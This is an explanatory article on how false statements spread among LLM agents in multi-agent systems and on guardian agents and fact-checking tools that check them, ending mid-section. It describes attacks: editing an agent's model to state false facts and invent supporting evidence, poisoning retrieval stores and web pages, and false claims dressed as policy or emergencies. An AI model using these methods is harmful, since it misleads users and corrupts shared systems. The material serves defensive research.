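# Guardian agents and fact-checking tools against misinformation in multi-agent AI systems

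## How false statements spread between AI agents and where they can be checked

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, called agents, that each run a large language model and exchange messages as they divide up a task. Each agent relies on what the others report, so a false statement that one of them reads or makes up can spread through the group and end up in the finished work. Researchers and software companies have proposed several safeguards, referred to here as checkers. A guardian agent is a separate agent that reads the other agents' messages or actions and can flag, correct or block them. A fact-checking tool is software that splits a text into claims, gathers evidence on each and returns a verdict. A trained detector is a model trained to identify suspect messages or senders. These checkers look for misinformation, meaning false statements that look harmless, whether or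 not anyone meant to deceive.

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and usually some tools and a memory. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical set of agents, used in the research feature of the company's Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the work and saves its plan to memory, several subagents search the web at the same time, and a citation agent attaches each claim in the finished text to a source.

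### One wrong number in a report on buses

Suppose a town council uses four AI agents to find out whether electric buses would suit it. A planner splits up the question, a researcher looks for facts on the web, a writer turns the findings into a report, and a reviewer either approves the draft or sends it back. The researcher sends its findings to the writer over a channel, a one-way connection between two agents. The pattern of channels is the system's topology. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) represents such a system as a directed graph, with agents as points and channels as arrows. The council's system is close to a chain. In a star, every message goes through one central agent, and in a mesh, every agent exchanges messages with every other. All four agents can also search a retrieval store, a collection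 of documents and past messages from which they draw context.

Suppose that these buses lose 25 percent of their range in freezing weather, but the researcher finds a web page high in the search results that puts the loss at 45 percent. This mistake is realistic, since human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of its agents consistently chose content farms over lower-ranked academic PDFs. The researcher tells the writer that range falls by 45 percent in winter and leaves out the link. The writer calculates that the council would need twelve spare buses to keep its January timetable, and includes them in the recommendations and the budget. Deleting the sentence with the 45 percent figure would then not help much, because the twelve buses would still be in the report.

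The reviewer then reads the draft, checks whether twelve spare buses follow from a 45 percent loss, finds that they do, and approves the report. Real models make the same mistake. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital forensics test by Trivedi in which language models received an examiner's interpretation that rested on an unsupported premise about how Windows 10 records file access. The models had the knowledge to object, but most of them confirmed the interpretation.

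Finally, the system saves the report to the retrieval store. A month later, someone asks it about school minibuses. The researcher finds the same web page again, along with the council report, and the two agree. Both copies of the 45 come from that web page, but nothing in the store records this. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which early errors that a system stores as assumptions later reappear as apparent corroboration. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a study of agents that each hold part of the evidence, recommends that designers separate first-hand evidence from repeated relaying for this reason.

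How quickly the number gets around depends on the topology. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, offer a simple model of it. They count an agent as having adopted a false claim when its output implies the claim or would fall apart without it. In each round, every neighbour that has adopted the claim gets one chance to pass it on, with probability $\beta$, so an agent with $k$ such neighbours adopts it with probability

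$$1-(1-\beta)^k.$$

For a mesh, the fitted value of $\beta$ was 0.37. An agent therefore has a 37 percent chance of adopting a claim if one neighbour holds it and a 75 percent chance if three do, assuming, as the model does, that the three attempts are independent. Across the fitted topologies, agents dropped claims they had already adopted at a rate of between zero and 2.5 percent per round, so the groups corrected themselves very little. A planted falsehood spread to every agent in five of the six software frameworks tested, including some that had a reviewer.

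### Where a false statement comes from

The researcher could have produced the 45 percent figure without any bad page, because language models invent facts and misread good sources. Xie and colleagues distinguish a factuality error, which contradicts the outside world, from a faithfulness error, which contradicts or goes beyond the evidence the agent had. Comparing the researcher's message with the page can catch only faithfulness errors. It would expose the mistake if the page gave 25 percent and the researcher wrote 45, but would find nothing wrong if the page itself gave 45.

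In the council's case, the researcher copied a false page in good faith. This makes it a misled agent, one that passes on a falsehood without ill intent. Outsiders can mislead an agent without access to the system. In March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV aired a demonstration in which an industry insider made up a wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing", and AI chatbots confidently recommended it (China Media Project, 2026). *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the investigation behind the broadcast found companies feeding promotional articles to AI models in bulk.

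An attacker can also take over an agent by tampering with its instructions or tools, so that it spreads false or harmful content. Li, Mi and colleagues tried both methods. They also planted false arguments in a shared retrieval store, which misleads the agents that search it without compromising any of them. Cryptographic signatures let agents verify who sent a message, but a compromised agent signs its false messages too, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that these pass undetected.

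The filters developers already have for abusive and malicious text mostly can't catch the false bus figure. A safety filter sorts text into categories of harm, and "range falls by 45 percent in winter" belongs to none of them. The true sentence has the same subject and polite tone, and differs by one digit.

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, gave three versions of Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, a large set of requests to write articles based on false claims. The two older versions flagged at most about a tenth of the requests in any language. The newest flagged 42.6 percent in English and 9.1 percent in Igbo, and Khan and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a new category for defamation. A request for an article about full-time jobs falling throughout the Biden administration did not clearly fit any category. Llama Guard may respond differently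 to messages between agents. But some of the claims in the requests were lurid, such as one that religious leaders sell women as slaves, so a dry false claim about buses is probably harder to catch.

To tell 45 from 25, a checker needs something to compare the number with. Sometimes the model's own knowledge is enough. Li, Mi and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts knowledge already stored in a model's parameters, which gives a checker a fair chance of catching it without looking anything up. But a model may not contain the range of this particular bus in January, and then only outside evidence can settle the question. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, however, that a fact-checking system can reach misleading conclusions if someone has poisoned the collection it searches.

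### Where a checker can stand, and what it can do

The earliest check can happen when a source comes in, before the researcher uses it. At that point, the checker has the whole page, with its address and date, and could look for the manufacturer's test records. Anthropic did a mild version of this when it added rules about source quality to its agents' prompts. A source check cannot catch a number that the researcher invented, because there is no bad source to find.

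A check on the message in transit covers that case. It reads the researcher's sentence before the writer receives it and works the same way however the number arose, but it has less evidence to work with because the link is gone. Xie and colleagues place their own defence at this point. Their software breaks each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record go through, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender. Any other claim counts as uncertain, and depending on the settings, the software either tags it and passes it along or first searches for evidence. The 45 percent would count as uncertain when it first appeared, unless the record already held the 25.

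A checker can also watch the sending agent over time. Five unusual numbers in a row from one agent stand out more than any one of them would alone, so this approach suits compromised agents. It does little to catch an error from the council's researcher, which read one bad page and has an otherwise clean history.

The last place to check is the final answer. A checker there can read the complete report, but it sees the 45 percent only after the writer has built on it. Xie and colleagues found that an error had contaminated 1.0 rounds of work on average when they stepped in to correct it at the second step, and 3.9 at the sixth. An early check can also fail, because even if a checker stops the researcher's message, the writer may run its own search and find the 45 percent on the same page. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, makes the general point that filtering one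 message isn't enough if the same effect can be reached another way.

When a checker doubts the 45 percent figure, its mildest option is to flag it. The writer then receives the number with a note that it is unconfirmed. This loses no information, but the writer may still use the number.

Correcting the message to 25 percent is the best outcome if the checker is right. But if the web page was accurate and the checker's reference was out of date, the correction would introduce a false number into the report, and the writer would have good reason to trust it.

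Blocking the message leaves the writer without the winter range. It might ask again, drop the topic, or make up a range itself. Xie and colleagues address this by sending the rejected claim back to the agent that made it, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite, and they cap the number of retries.

The harshest response is to isolate the researcher by cutting its channels. This stops the 45 percent figure, but also everything else the researcher found, including the correct prices and charging times. *SAIGuard* (2026) objects to isolation for this reason and proposes rewriting the risky message instead. The objection is weaker when an attacker controls the agent, because its next message may well be false too.

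Isolating an agent also does nothing about what it has already sent. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) withdrew the agent that had been promoting a false claim but left its published articles and the other agents' memories unchanged. Acceptance of the claim among the remaining agents changed by less than one percentage point. In the council's system, somebody therefore also has to clean the retrieval store, or next month's minibus report will be wrong. *SoK* classes rolling back such shared records as a separate defence.

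### How to tell whether a check works

Experiments on these defences mostly report some version of four numbers.

| Measure | What it counts | In the bus example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of cases in which the attacker's intended false or harmful result appears | Reports that rely on a planted 45 percent |
| Task success rate | The share of tasks that the system completes acceptably | Reports the council could use |
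| Missed falsehoods | The share of false messages that the checker lets through | The 45 percent reaches the writer untouched |
| False alarms | The share of correct messages that the checker flags, alters or blocks | The checker blocks a correct charging time |

Searching a report for "45" is an unreliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded. The number appears in a report that mentions the false 45 percent figure only to reject it, and it can be missing from one that still recommends twelve spare buses because of that figure. Xie and colleagues therefore count how often agents adopt a false claim instead of how often they repeat it. Attack success has no clear meaning when nobody is attacking, so Becker and colleagues, whose agents were all well-intentioned, report how many answers were right.

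Measuring task success usually requires a judge. Li, Mi and colleagues have a language model score each final answer from 0 to 10 for how closely it matches a reference solution, and they count the task as a success if the score is above a set threshold. Their system succeeded on 87.47 percent of tasks with no attack and on 67.70 percent under attack. Since roughly one task in eight failed even without an attack, blaming misinformation for every failure under attack would overstate its effect.

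Rates of missed falsehoods and false alarms should be reported together, because a checker can always lower one at the expense of the other by flagging more or fewer messages. Both rates also apply only to the kind of bad message tested. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran one version of Llama Guard on two test sets. On a curated set of violations, it missed 15 percent and wrongly blocked 9 percent of acceptable cases. On AgentDojo, which tests whether planted text can hijack an agent that uses tools, it missed 46 percent and wrongly blocked 10 percent. A good score against one kind of harm is weak evidence of how a checker will perform against another, and neither test set measured how well it catches polite false statements.

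A defence has to be tested on tasks where nothing is wrong as well as on attacks, because a checker that blocked every message would reduce the attack success rate to zero but also stop the agents from finishing their work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) did this with safety filters for agents that act through a physical or simulated body. Without a filter, the agent completed 61.87 percent of the safe tasks. With the least disruptive filter it completed 59.20 percent, and with another, which raised false alarms on 26.76 percent of the safe tasks, it completed 45.15 percent. Becker and colleagues tested a simpler defence, a one-sentence warning in the agents' instructions that their context might be unreliable. When the context was true and the agents settled on an answer by voting, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy.

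## The 2024 proposal for guardian agents

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal that a separate agent should watch the others for misinformation, in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*. Most of the paper concerns an attack. They planted a false fact in one agent, put it in a chat room with others, and measured how often the others then gave the same false answer. The abstract names guardian agents as a possible defence, and a discussion near the end describes how they might work.

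The July 2024 paper used Vicuna 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 7B, which were small models even then. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would accept misinformation.

### A chat room with one compromised agent

The chat room imitates a platform where outside developers bring their own agents. The platform writes all the instructions, so an attacker can't tell an agent to lie. It gives each agent a random name, gender, personality, style and set of hobbies, and asks the group to discuss a piece of knowledge. But the attacker has full access to one agent's model before that agent joins. In the main experiment, five agents spoke in turn for three rounds, the compromised agent went first, and every agent could read every message.

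Ju and colleagues took the false facts from 1,000 items in CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts from Wikipedia with false alternatives. One item changes the sport of Kenny Lofton, a baseball player, to football.

In the attack, Ju and colleagues first trained the agent to support its answers with detailed evidence, even if it had to invent it. They then altered the model's stored knowledge so that it stated the false fact as true. The agent had no instruction to deceive anyone. Its average score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, changed by less than half a percent, so a routine test of its abilities would not have exposed the attack.

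Made-up evidence mattered because it could make a model more likely to give a false answer. When Ju and colleagues questioned Vicuna on its own, it gave the false answer 1.5 percent of the time. This rose to 47.7 percent when the prompt stated the false answer, and to 87.1 percent when the prompt also contained supporting evidence that Vicuna had invented. Gemma gave the false answer in 96.0 percent of cases when the prompt stated it, even without evidence.

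### How often the other agents gave the false answer

The benign agents almost never gave the false answers without the conversation. After three rounds of conversation, they gave the false answers 38 to 51 percent of the time, depending on the model.

| False answers from benign agents on CounterFact | Vicuna 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised agent speaks first (main experiment) | 42.25% | 38.43% | 50.85% |
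| Same conversation, question reworded | 26.65% | 31.78% | 28.68% |
| Agents speak in random order | 48.70% | 56.60% | 55.58% |
| Compromised agent speaks last | 31.15% | 49.48% | 21.93% |
| After the chat, with ten stored excerpts | 40.50% | 40.40% | 50.70% |

Some of these answers depended on the wording of the question. When Ju and colleagues reworded it, Gemma's rate fell from about half to under a third. But rewording made little difference on zsRE, a second dataset, so the agents were not merely repeating a phrase.

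The conversation also affected the compromised agent. The altered Vicuna gave the planted answer 98.60 percent of the time on its own, but only 62.70 percent after talking to the others. Gemma showed a similar drop, while LLaMA barely changed. Ordinary discussion can therefore make a compromised agent repeat a planted falsehood less often, though here it also spread the falsehood to the other agents.

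False answers gradually became more common as the conversation went on. But in a different task, *When Truth Is Distributed* found that one deceptive agent made groups less likely to reach a correct majority, and that about 85 percent of the final effect appeared as soon as the agents began to communicate. A guardian that waited several rounds for a suspicious pattern would be too late to prevent much of that effect.

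Group size had a less regular effect, and Ju and colleagues tested it only with Vicuna. The rate was 45.80 percent with two agents, 41.20 with three, 42.25 with five and 28.75 with ten. They conclude that smaller communities are more vulnerable, but most of the difference comes from the group of ten. The compromised agent may have had less influence there because it wrote only three of the thirty messages, compared with three of fifteen in the group of five.

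Random speaking order produced the most false answers with all three models. Ju and colleagues suggest that random order keeps the benign agents from becoming consistently sceptical of the compromised one, but they did not test this. They also argue that the compromised agent is more effective when it speaks first than when it speaks last, because the opening message shapes the discussion. This was true for Vicuna and Gemma, but the opposite was true for LLaMA, so a guardian could not concentrate on the first speaker.

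Insulting falsehoods spread less well. In a "toxic" version of the dataset, which replaced Lofton's sport with "beggar", the benign agents gave the false answer 15 to 18 percent of the time. Ju and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the models' safety training.

Later experiments differ on how much harm one bad agent can do. In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited one of three coders in a programming team to hold false beliefs, such as that Python removes duplicates with a function called "distinct" instead of "set". A team built on the model Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded on 71.46 percent of tasks without the edits and on 70.98 to 71.71 percent with them, depending on the editing method. The teams tended to find solutions that avoided the disputed function, but performance collapsed when there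 were too many false facts. False beliefs are also easier to detect in programming than in the chat room, because an agent in the team runs the code and a wrong function can cause a visible error.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes a case more like the chat room. One malicious agent introduced a fabricated account of a news story into a discussion, while the other agents together had enough true evidence to refute it. The fabrication still spread, and the other agents moved towards the malicious agent's position.

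### False answers from stored conversations

An agent that leaves the chat room no longer sees the false messages unless it has saved them. Ju and colleagues therefore tested what happens when benign agents save their chat histories in a retrieval store. They split each conversation into fifteen excerpts, one for each agent in each round, and later asked the agents questions outside the chat room. The agents could consult the most relevant excerpts but could no longer see the full conversation.

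With ten excerpts, the agents gave the false answer about as often as they had in the chat room, even though the compromised agent was no longer involved. Vicuna's rate of false answers rose from 27.0 percent with one excerpt to 40.5 percent with ten, while its rate of correct answers rose only from 26.5 to 28.5 percent. More excerpts did not help much, probably because many of them came from the same contaminated conversation.

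Ju and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of this test. In the first, the store holds 800 of the 1,000 conversations and the remaining 200 supply the test questions. In the second, the store holds all 1,000, only one of which concerns the false fact. The second is more plausible because the first, taken literally, would leave the agents with no false excerpt to find. The exact percentages still deserve some caution.

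To clean such a store, a guardian would have to find repetitions of a falsehood as well as the original. In an experiment from *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents were scheduling a meeting, and adversarial agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim, removed messages from its conversation and asked it again. Removing the single message that mattered most still left half of the answers false. Removing a selected set, on average 8.2 of the 16.8 messages, raised correct answers from 18 to 80 percent.

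### What the paper proposed

Ju and colleagues propose adding a guardian agent to the conversation as a defence. In the Kenny Lofton example, the guardian would read the messages, notice the claim that he plays football, and use a fact-checking tool such as FacTool to compare it with trusted databases and other outside sources. After finding that Lofton plays baseball, the guardian would discuss the mistake with the other agents to correct it.

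The proposal also includes changing the ordinary agents' instructions. A platform or an agent's owner could tell agents to compare new information with several sources, reason through whether it is plausible, and consider how credible its source is. This would be easy in the chat room, where the platform already writes the instructions. But the compromised agent would compare the false fact with its own altered knowledge, and an agent with a retrieval store might mistake several excerpts from one conversation for several sources.

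Ju and colleagues tested none of this in the July 2024 paper. They present guardian agents and sceptical instructions as directions for future work.

### What the proposal leaves undecided

The guardian is supposed to scan for "misinformation markers", but Ju and colleagues do not say what these are. The false claim "Kenny Lofton plays football" looks like any other sentence about an athlete. In their experiment, choosing which claims to check is easy because each conversation is about one known fact. The agents planning the town council's electric buses would exchange dozens of claims about range, prices and charging times, and the guardian would have to check them all or guess which ones were doubtful. Made-up evidence would add more claims to check. A database can contradict the claim about Lofton's sport, but if an agent cites a study that does not exist, the guardian can only fail to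 find it.

The proposal requires trusted sources but includes no method for choosing them. Wikipedia would usually be enough for the facts in the experiment, since they came from there. For other questions, a guardian would search the open web, which people can manipulate. Search Engine Land reports that researchers at Cornell Tech got AI research agents to recommend fake products by adding short comments to public pages that the agents tended to retrieve. A guardian that ran the same search could find the same comments and confirm the false recommendation.

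Even a correct guardian has to persuade the other agents. The early tests with single models give some reason for optimism, because a model that readily accepts false claims presented with evidence may also accept true ones presented that way. But by the time the guardian speaks, several agents may already be repeating the error. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) proposes a way to measure this difficulty. Five agents spend four turns building on a false premise, such as the idea that eating only lemons cures cancer. They then receive an authoritative statement of the truth, and the test is whether their later messages reject the premise. A guardian that joins the chat as one more participant may have less authority than that statement.

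Correcting a compromised agent in conversation also leaves its model unchanged, so the agent can repeat the same false fact in its next conversation. Dialogue won't suit every error. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) suggests that a failed search may require a rewritten query, and that weak evidence may require a more limited answer.

Finally, the guardian can be wrong. If it runs on the same model as the other agents, it could accept the same made-up evidence. It could also "correct" a true statement, and the proposal includes no way to measure such false alarms. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, argues that strong verification needs an outside instrument whose errors are less correlated with those of the agents it checks. Its examples are a test a computer can run, a measurement withheld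 from the agents, and a person with access to the truth. A fact-checking tool may provide some of this independence, but the guardian would still choose which claims to send to it.

### Later tests of parts of the design

No one appears to have published a test of the complete design, in which a separate agent watches the conversation, checks claims against outside sources with a fact-checking tool, and persuades the other agents to correct their errors. Several later projects have tested parts of it.

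Another version of *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, undated but apparently a revision, adds tests of two defences: instructions that encourage agents to verify what they share, and "supervisory agents" that oversee the conversation. According to its abstract, both significantly reduced the spread of false facts. The abstract does not give the size of the reduction or mention a fact-checking tool, so it supports supervision in general more than the specific 2024 proposal.

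The software that Xie and colleagues built comes closer to the proposal on fact-checking, because it can search for outside evidence. It kept the planted error from taking hold in the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. But it is a layer between the agents and does not take part in their discussion. It can stop a claim before the other agents read it, so there is less need to persuade them afterwards.

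Other checkers do not use outside sources. The verifier that Becker and colleagues tested reads a group discussion once and judges doubtful claims from its own knowledge. The corrective agent that Li, Mi and colleagues designed also relies on what its model already knows. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "guardian agent" that reads everything an agent has written so far and scores how suspicious its newest message is. This could reveal a pattern of odd behaviour, but the score alone does not correct a false claim.

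*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues for a separate monitor on the grounds that an ordinary agent sees only its own part of a conversation and can miss coordinated manipulation. It also evaluates one prototype. The argument is weaker for the chat room of Ju and colleagues, where every agent sees every message, so a guardian there would need better sources or better judgment than the other agents. The Sentinel monitor can also refer a case to a human reviewer, an option the 2024 proposal does not mention.

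## Fact-checking tools and their use between agents

Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) designed FacTool to find factual errors in chatbots' answers. Ju and colleagues suggested it for their guardian agent. Later tools follow much the same procedure, with newer models and more careful searches.

### One message with three claims

Suppose the researcher in the town council's system sends the writer this message: "These buses lose 45 percent of their range in freezing weather. That cuts it from 300 kilometres to 165. The depot has room for twelve more." As before, the true loss is 25 percent, but the depot does have room for twelve more.

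The tool first splits the message into separate claims, usually by prompting a language model. FacTool prompts the model for claims of at most fifteen words that each describe one fact, with pronouns replaced by what they refer to. Each claim has to make sense on its own, because a search for "the depot has room for twelve more" is useless without the word "buses" and the name of the town.

Next, the tool selects the claims it can check. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) uses a language model to drop opinions and statements too vague to verify. All three claims in the message would pass this filter because they are factual. But the evidence about the depot is in the council's own files, so the tool's next step, a web search, won't find it.

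It then writes queries. FacTool writes two search queries for each general factual claim, and the system by Trinh and colleagues writes several from different angles, using synonyms. For the range claim, "winter range test" plus the name of the bus would be a sensible query. Adding the number 45 would be riskier because it could bring up the same bad page the researcher used. For the arithmetic, FacTool writes a line of Python code instead of a search query.

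FacTool gathers evidence from the short excerpts that Google shows with its results. Trinh and colleagues argue that these excerpts often lack necessary context. Their system takes the top ten results and discards those from publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, considers unreliable or strongly partisan. It then reads the full text of the highest-ranked page that remains. For unrated sources, the system looks at signs such as a .gov or .edu address, which would help little in judging a bus manufacturer's test results.

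A language model then compares each claim with the evidence. If the search found the manufacturer's tests, the model should reject the 45 percent figure. The Python code confirms that 300 kilometres minus 45 percent is 165 kilometres, and the search for the depot finds nothing.

Two of the three claims go wrong at the last step, the verdict. FacTool can only label a claim "true" or "false". Trinh and colleagues use "supported" and "not supported", and count a claim that lacks reliable evidence as "not supported". The true claim about the depot would therefore get the same verdict as the false claim about the range. The software that Xie and colleagues built avoids this by leaving such claims marked as uncertain.

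Meanwhile, the 165 kilometres would pass as true because the calculation is correct, but it starts from the wrong loss, and the real winter range is 225 kilometres. Chern and colleagues found the same weakness in a word problem about a shop where every second glass is cheaper. ChatGPT calculated the total at full price for every glass, and FacTool missed the mistake because it checked only the multiplication. To handle the bus message correctly, a tool would have to record that the 165 depends on the 45 and withdraw both.

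### How accurate the tools are

In their test on general questions, Chern and colleagues collected 50 answers from ChatGPT and extracted 233 claims, of which 177 were true and 56 false. FacTool, running on GPT-4, judged 84.1 percent of the claims correctly. GPT-4 scored 79.8 percent when it relied on its own knowledge and was given three worked examples. A program that called every claim true would have scored 76 percent.

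Much of the benefit of FacTool's search does not show up in its accuracy. The published rates imply that the search halved the number of false claims let through, from 22 of 56 with GPT-4 on its own to 11 with FacTool. The number of true claims wrongly rejected barely changed, from 25 to 26.

FacTool's accuracy fell to 74.3 percent when the older ChatGPT model wrote the queries and judged the evidence, which is lower than it would have scored by calling everything true. In one case, the model had good evidence but misread it. It denied that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, and cited as proof that a man had created it in San Francisco.

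FacTool did best on citations. Of 186 references in ChatGPT's literature reviews, 153 were false, and FacTool classified 98.4 percent of the 186 correctly. GPT-4 classified at most 44.8 percent correctly without a search. Citations suit this kind of tool because Google Scholar lists most published papers, so a missing title is strong evidence that the paper doesn't exist. The same approach could help detect studies invented by research agents.

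These scores cover only the claims that ChatGPT extracted from the answers. If ChatGPT missed a false statement, the omission did not lower FacTool's scores.

Two later systems use GPT-4o. *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, an agent that can search the web, look up a source in a list of 2,847 credibility ratings, and run calculations. The agent can also change its plan if the first search finds too little.

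*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system, ED2D, which runs a debate in which four agents argue that a claim is true and four argue that it is false. The system retrieves Wikipedia passages for the debaters to use and labels each as supporting, refuting or neutral. A panel of judge agents then scores both sides on qualities such as factuality and reasoning. The two sides' scores in each category always add up to seven, which rules out a tie, so ED2D has to call every claim real or fake.

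| System | Test | Accuracy with outside evidence | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool with GPT-4 | 233 claims from ChatGPT's answers | 84.1% | 79.8% (GPT-4 checks from its own knowledge) |
| Cui and colleagues | FakeNewsNet, real and fake news articles | 89.7% | 85.1% (GPT-4o alone) |
| Cui and colleagues | LIAR, political statements with six grades of truth | 65.7% | 60.6% (GPT-4o alone) |
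| Cui and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 86.2% | 83.8% (GPT-4o alone) |
| ED2D | Snopes25, recent claims from a fact-checking site | 77.9% | 74.1% (similar debate without retrieval) |

The gains in the table are modest, between two and five percentage points. When Cui and colleagues removed their tools one at a time on FakeNewsNet, the score fell by 3.6 points without web search, 2.4 without the credibility ratings, and 0.5 without the calculator. Evidence helped a weaker method more. GPT-4o scored 60.0 percent on Snopes25 when it answered directly and 69.4 percent when it also received evidence.

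Trinh and colleagues report a 12.3 percent relative improvement in macro-F1 over earlier methods. Macro-F1 is a score that balances missed falsehoods against false alarms and gives each verdict equal weight. They tested only 100 claims from each of three datasets.

Snopes25 is the hardest of these tests to pass from memory. It contains 448 claims that editors at Snopes checked between January and June 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. ED2D accepted 49 of the 252 false claims and rejected 50 of the 196 true ones. If it rejected true claims in messages between agents at the same rate, and its mistakes were independent, a message with four true claims would have a 31 percent chance of raising no false alarm.

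The rate may not carry over to messages between agents, where it could be higher or lower. Most of these tests use news stories, political statements and rumours that were written for the public and had often already been investigated, while agents mostly write to each other about the task at hand. The models tested are also old by now, so a current model might do better with the same tools.

### Experiments with checks between agents

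Few researchers seem to have measured the effect of checking claims between agents. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes one experiment that closely resembles the council's system. Four agents, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, worked in a chain to answer 140 questions about company accounts. After the researcher had extracted the figures, Singh and Pawar altered 346 of them, typically changing amounts of money by 15 to 40 percent.

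In the paper's opening example, a wrong figure for Boeing's costs spreads much as the 45 percent figure did in the bus report. The analyst calculates an increase from it, the writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the result.

With no checks, 60.7 percent of the false figures remained in the final report. Checking after every agent and passing corrections to the next one reduced this to 16.2 percent. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6 to 68.6 percent. The check straight after the researcher alone caught 75.4 percent of the errors, compared with 76.9 percent for all the checks together.

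Singh and Pawar also tried a single check at the end, which left 58.4 percent of the errors in place. They conclude that timing matters more than the method of checking. The comparison is unfair, though, because they gave the final check no way to correct anything. In a separate experiment, they compared the figures in the final text with reference values and still found 67.1 percent of the errors. A system that sent bad reports back to the researcher could have fixed some of those errors.

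The results without reference values are better evidence for early checking. In that condition, GPT-4o spotted 72.0 percent of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9 percent after the reviewer had finished.

The checker between the agents also had an unusual advantage because it could compare numbers with trusted reference values, allowing a difference of 2 percent. This simple program never had to search for evidence or choose between sources, and only one of its 266 interventions rejected a correct value. A tool that had to find the figures on the web would probably be less accurate.

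Even these nearly perfect corrections didn't always reach the report. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the false number without adding the correct one. This left gaps, and the average quality score was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.16 without any checks.

Xie and colleagues tested their software against deliberate attacks instead of altered figures. They planted one false claim in each run, in tasks involving data analysis, mathematics or school science. Some claims appeared on their own, while others came with an appeal to company policy or a made-up security emergency, which made agents much more likely to accept them.

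The software kept the false claim out of the final result in 89 percent of runs on its fastest setting and 94 percent on its strictest, compared with 32 percent when agents reviewed their own messages before sending them. In MetaGPT, one of the three frameworks tested, self-review worked reasonably well against a claim stated without support, keeping it out of 82.5 percent of results. That share fell to 5 percent when the claim cited company policy.

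Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the software to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the software | Runs with a clean final result |
|---|---|
| Does not split messages into claims | 40.0% |
| Does not screen or verify claims | 14.4% |
| Does not block or return false claims | 3.1% |
| No defence at all | 2.2% |

A version that identifies false claims but doesn't stop them barely helps. Splitting messages helps partly because the software can remove one sentence and keep the rest. AGrail, a safety filter that Xie and colleagues adapted for comparison, replaced whole messages with a placeholder. It kept the false claim out of 79 percent of final results, but only 11 percent of runs produced a result that was both usable and free of the false claim. The claim-by-claim software did so in 88 to 93 percent of runs.

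The software uses a small model, trained only for this kind of comparison, to decide whether a new claim follows from the record of confirmed claims. On a set of claims labelled by people, this model wrongly accepted 2.3 percent of the claims that did not follow, while the much larger GPT-4o-mini accepted 20.5 percent. Judging by the percentages, the set probably had only about fifty claims, so the exact gap is uncertain.

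The results were weaker on LangGraph, a framework in which a supervisor hands work to other agents. Against claims presented as security warnings, the share of clean results there was 76.7 percent at every setting, so stricter checking made no difference. Xie and colleagues also supplied their own knowledge base, which GPT-4o-mini used to judge uncertain claims, so the checker had good references available, as in the experiment with company accounts. Because every defence run contained a planted claim, the results don't show how often the software would delay correct messages in normal use.

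*When Evidence Shapes Collaboration* (2026) describes a third design, in which a verifier compares the agents' intermediate answers with retrieved evidence, then either revises a faulty answer or ends the run. Ending the run over one doubtful sentence is drastic, but it may be reasonable if everything that follows would depend on that sentence.

### Claims that a search can't settle

The claim about the depot is typical of what agents tell each other. They report private data, plans and newly calculated results, which no web page confirms. A plan such as "the writer will add a section on charging" has no evidence for or against it until the writer has finished.

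Private records need a different kind of check. *PCM* (2026) considers an agent that asks another to refund 120 dollars on order 81. A signature on the request doesn't show that the customer is owed anything. In the proposed system, the agent's tool calls go through a separate service that signs a record of each one, and the agent can't write to these records. The receiving agent can then compare the claim with the record. In the council's system, such a record could prove that the researcher read "twelve spaces" in the depot's database, but not that the database was up to date.

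A tool can also return a wrong intermediate result that looks normal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 percent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent. A checker that only compares the agent's message with the tool's output would miss such an error because the two would match. To catch it, the checker would need to rerun the calculation from the original data.

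When a claim cannot be verified, a system can still keep it marked as uncertain. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed each one through five agents. They told every agent to write a "concise verified summary" but gave it no means of checking the claim.
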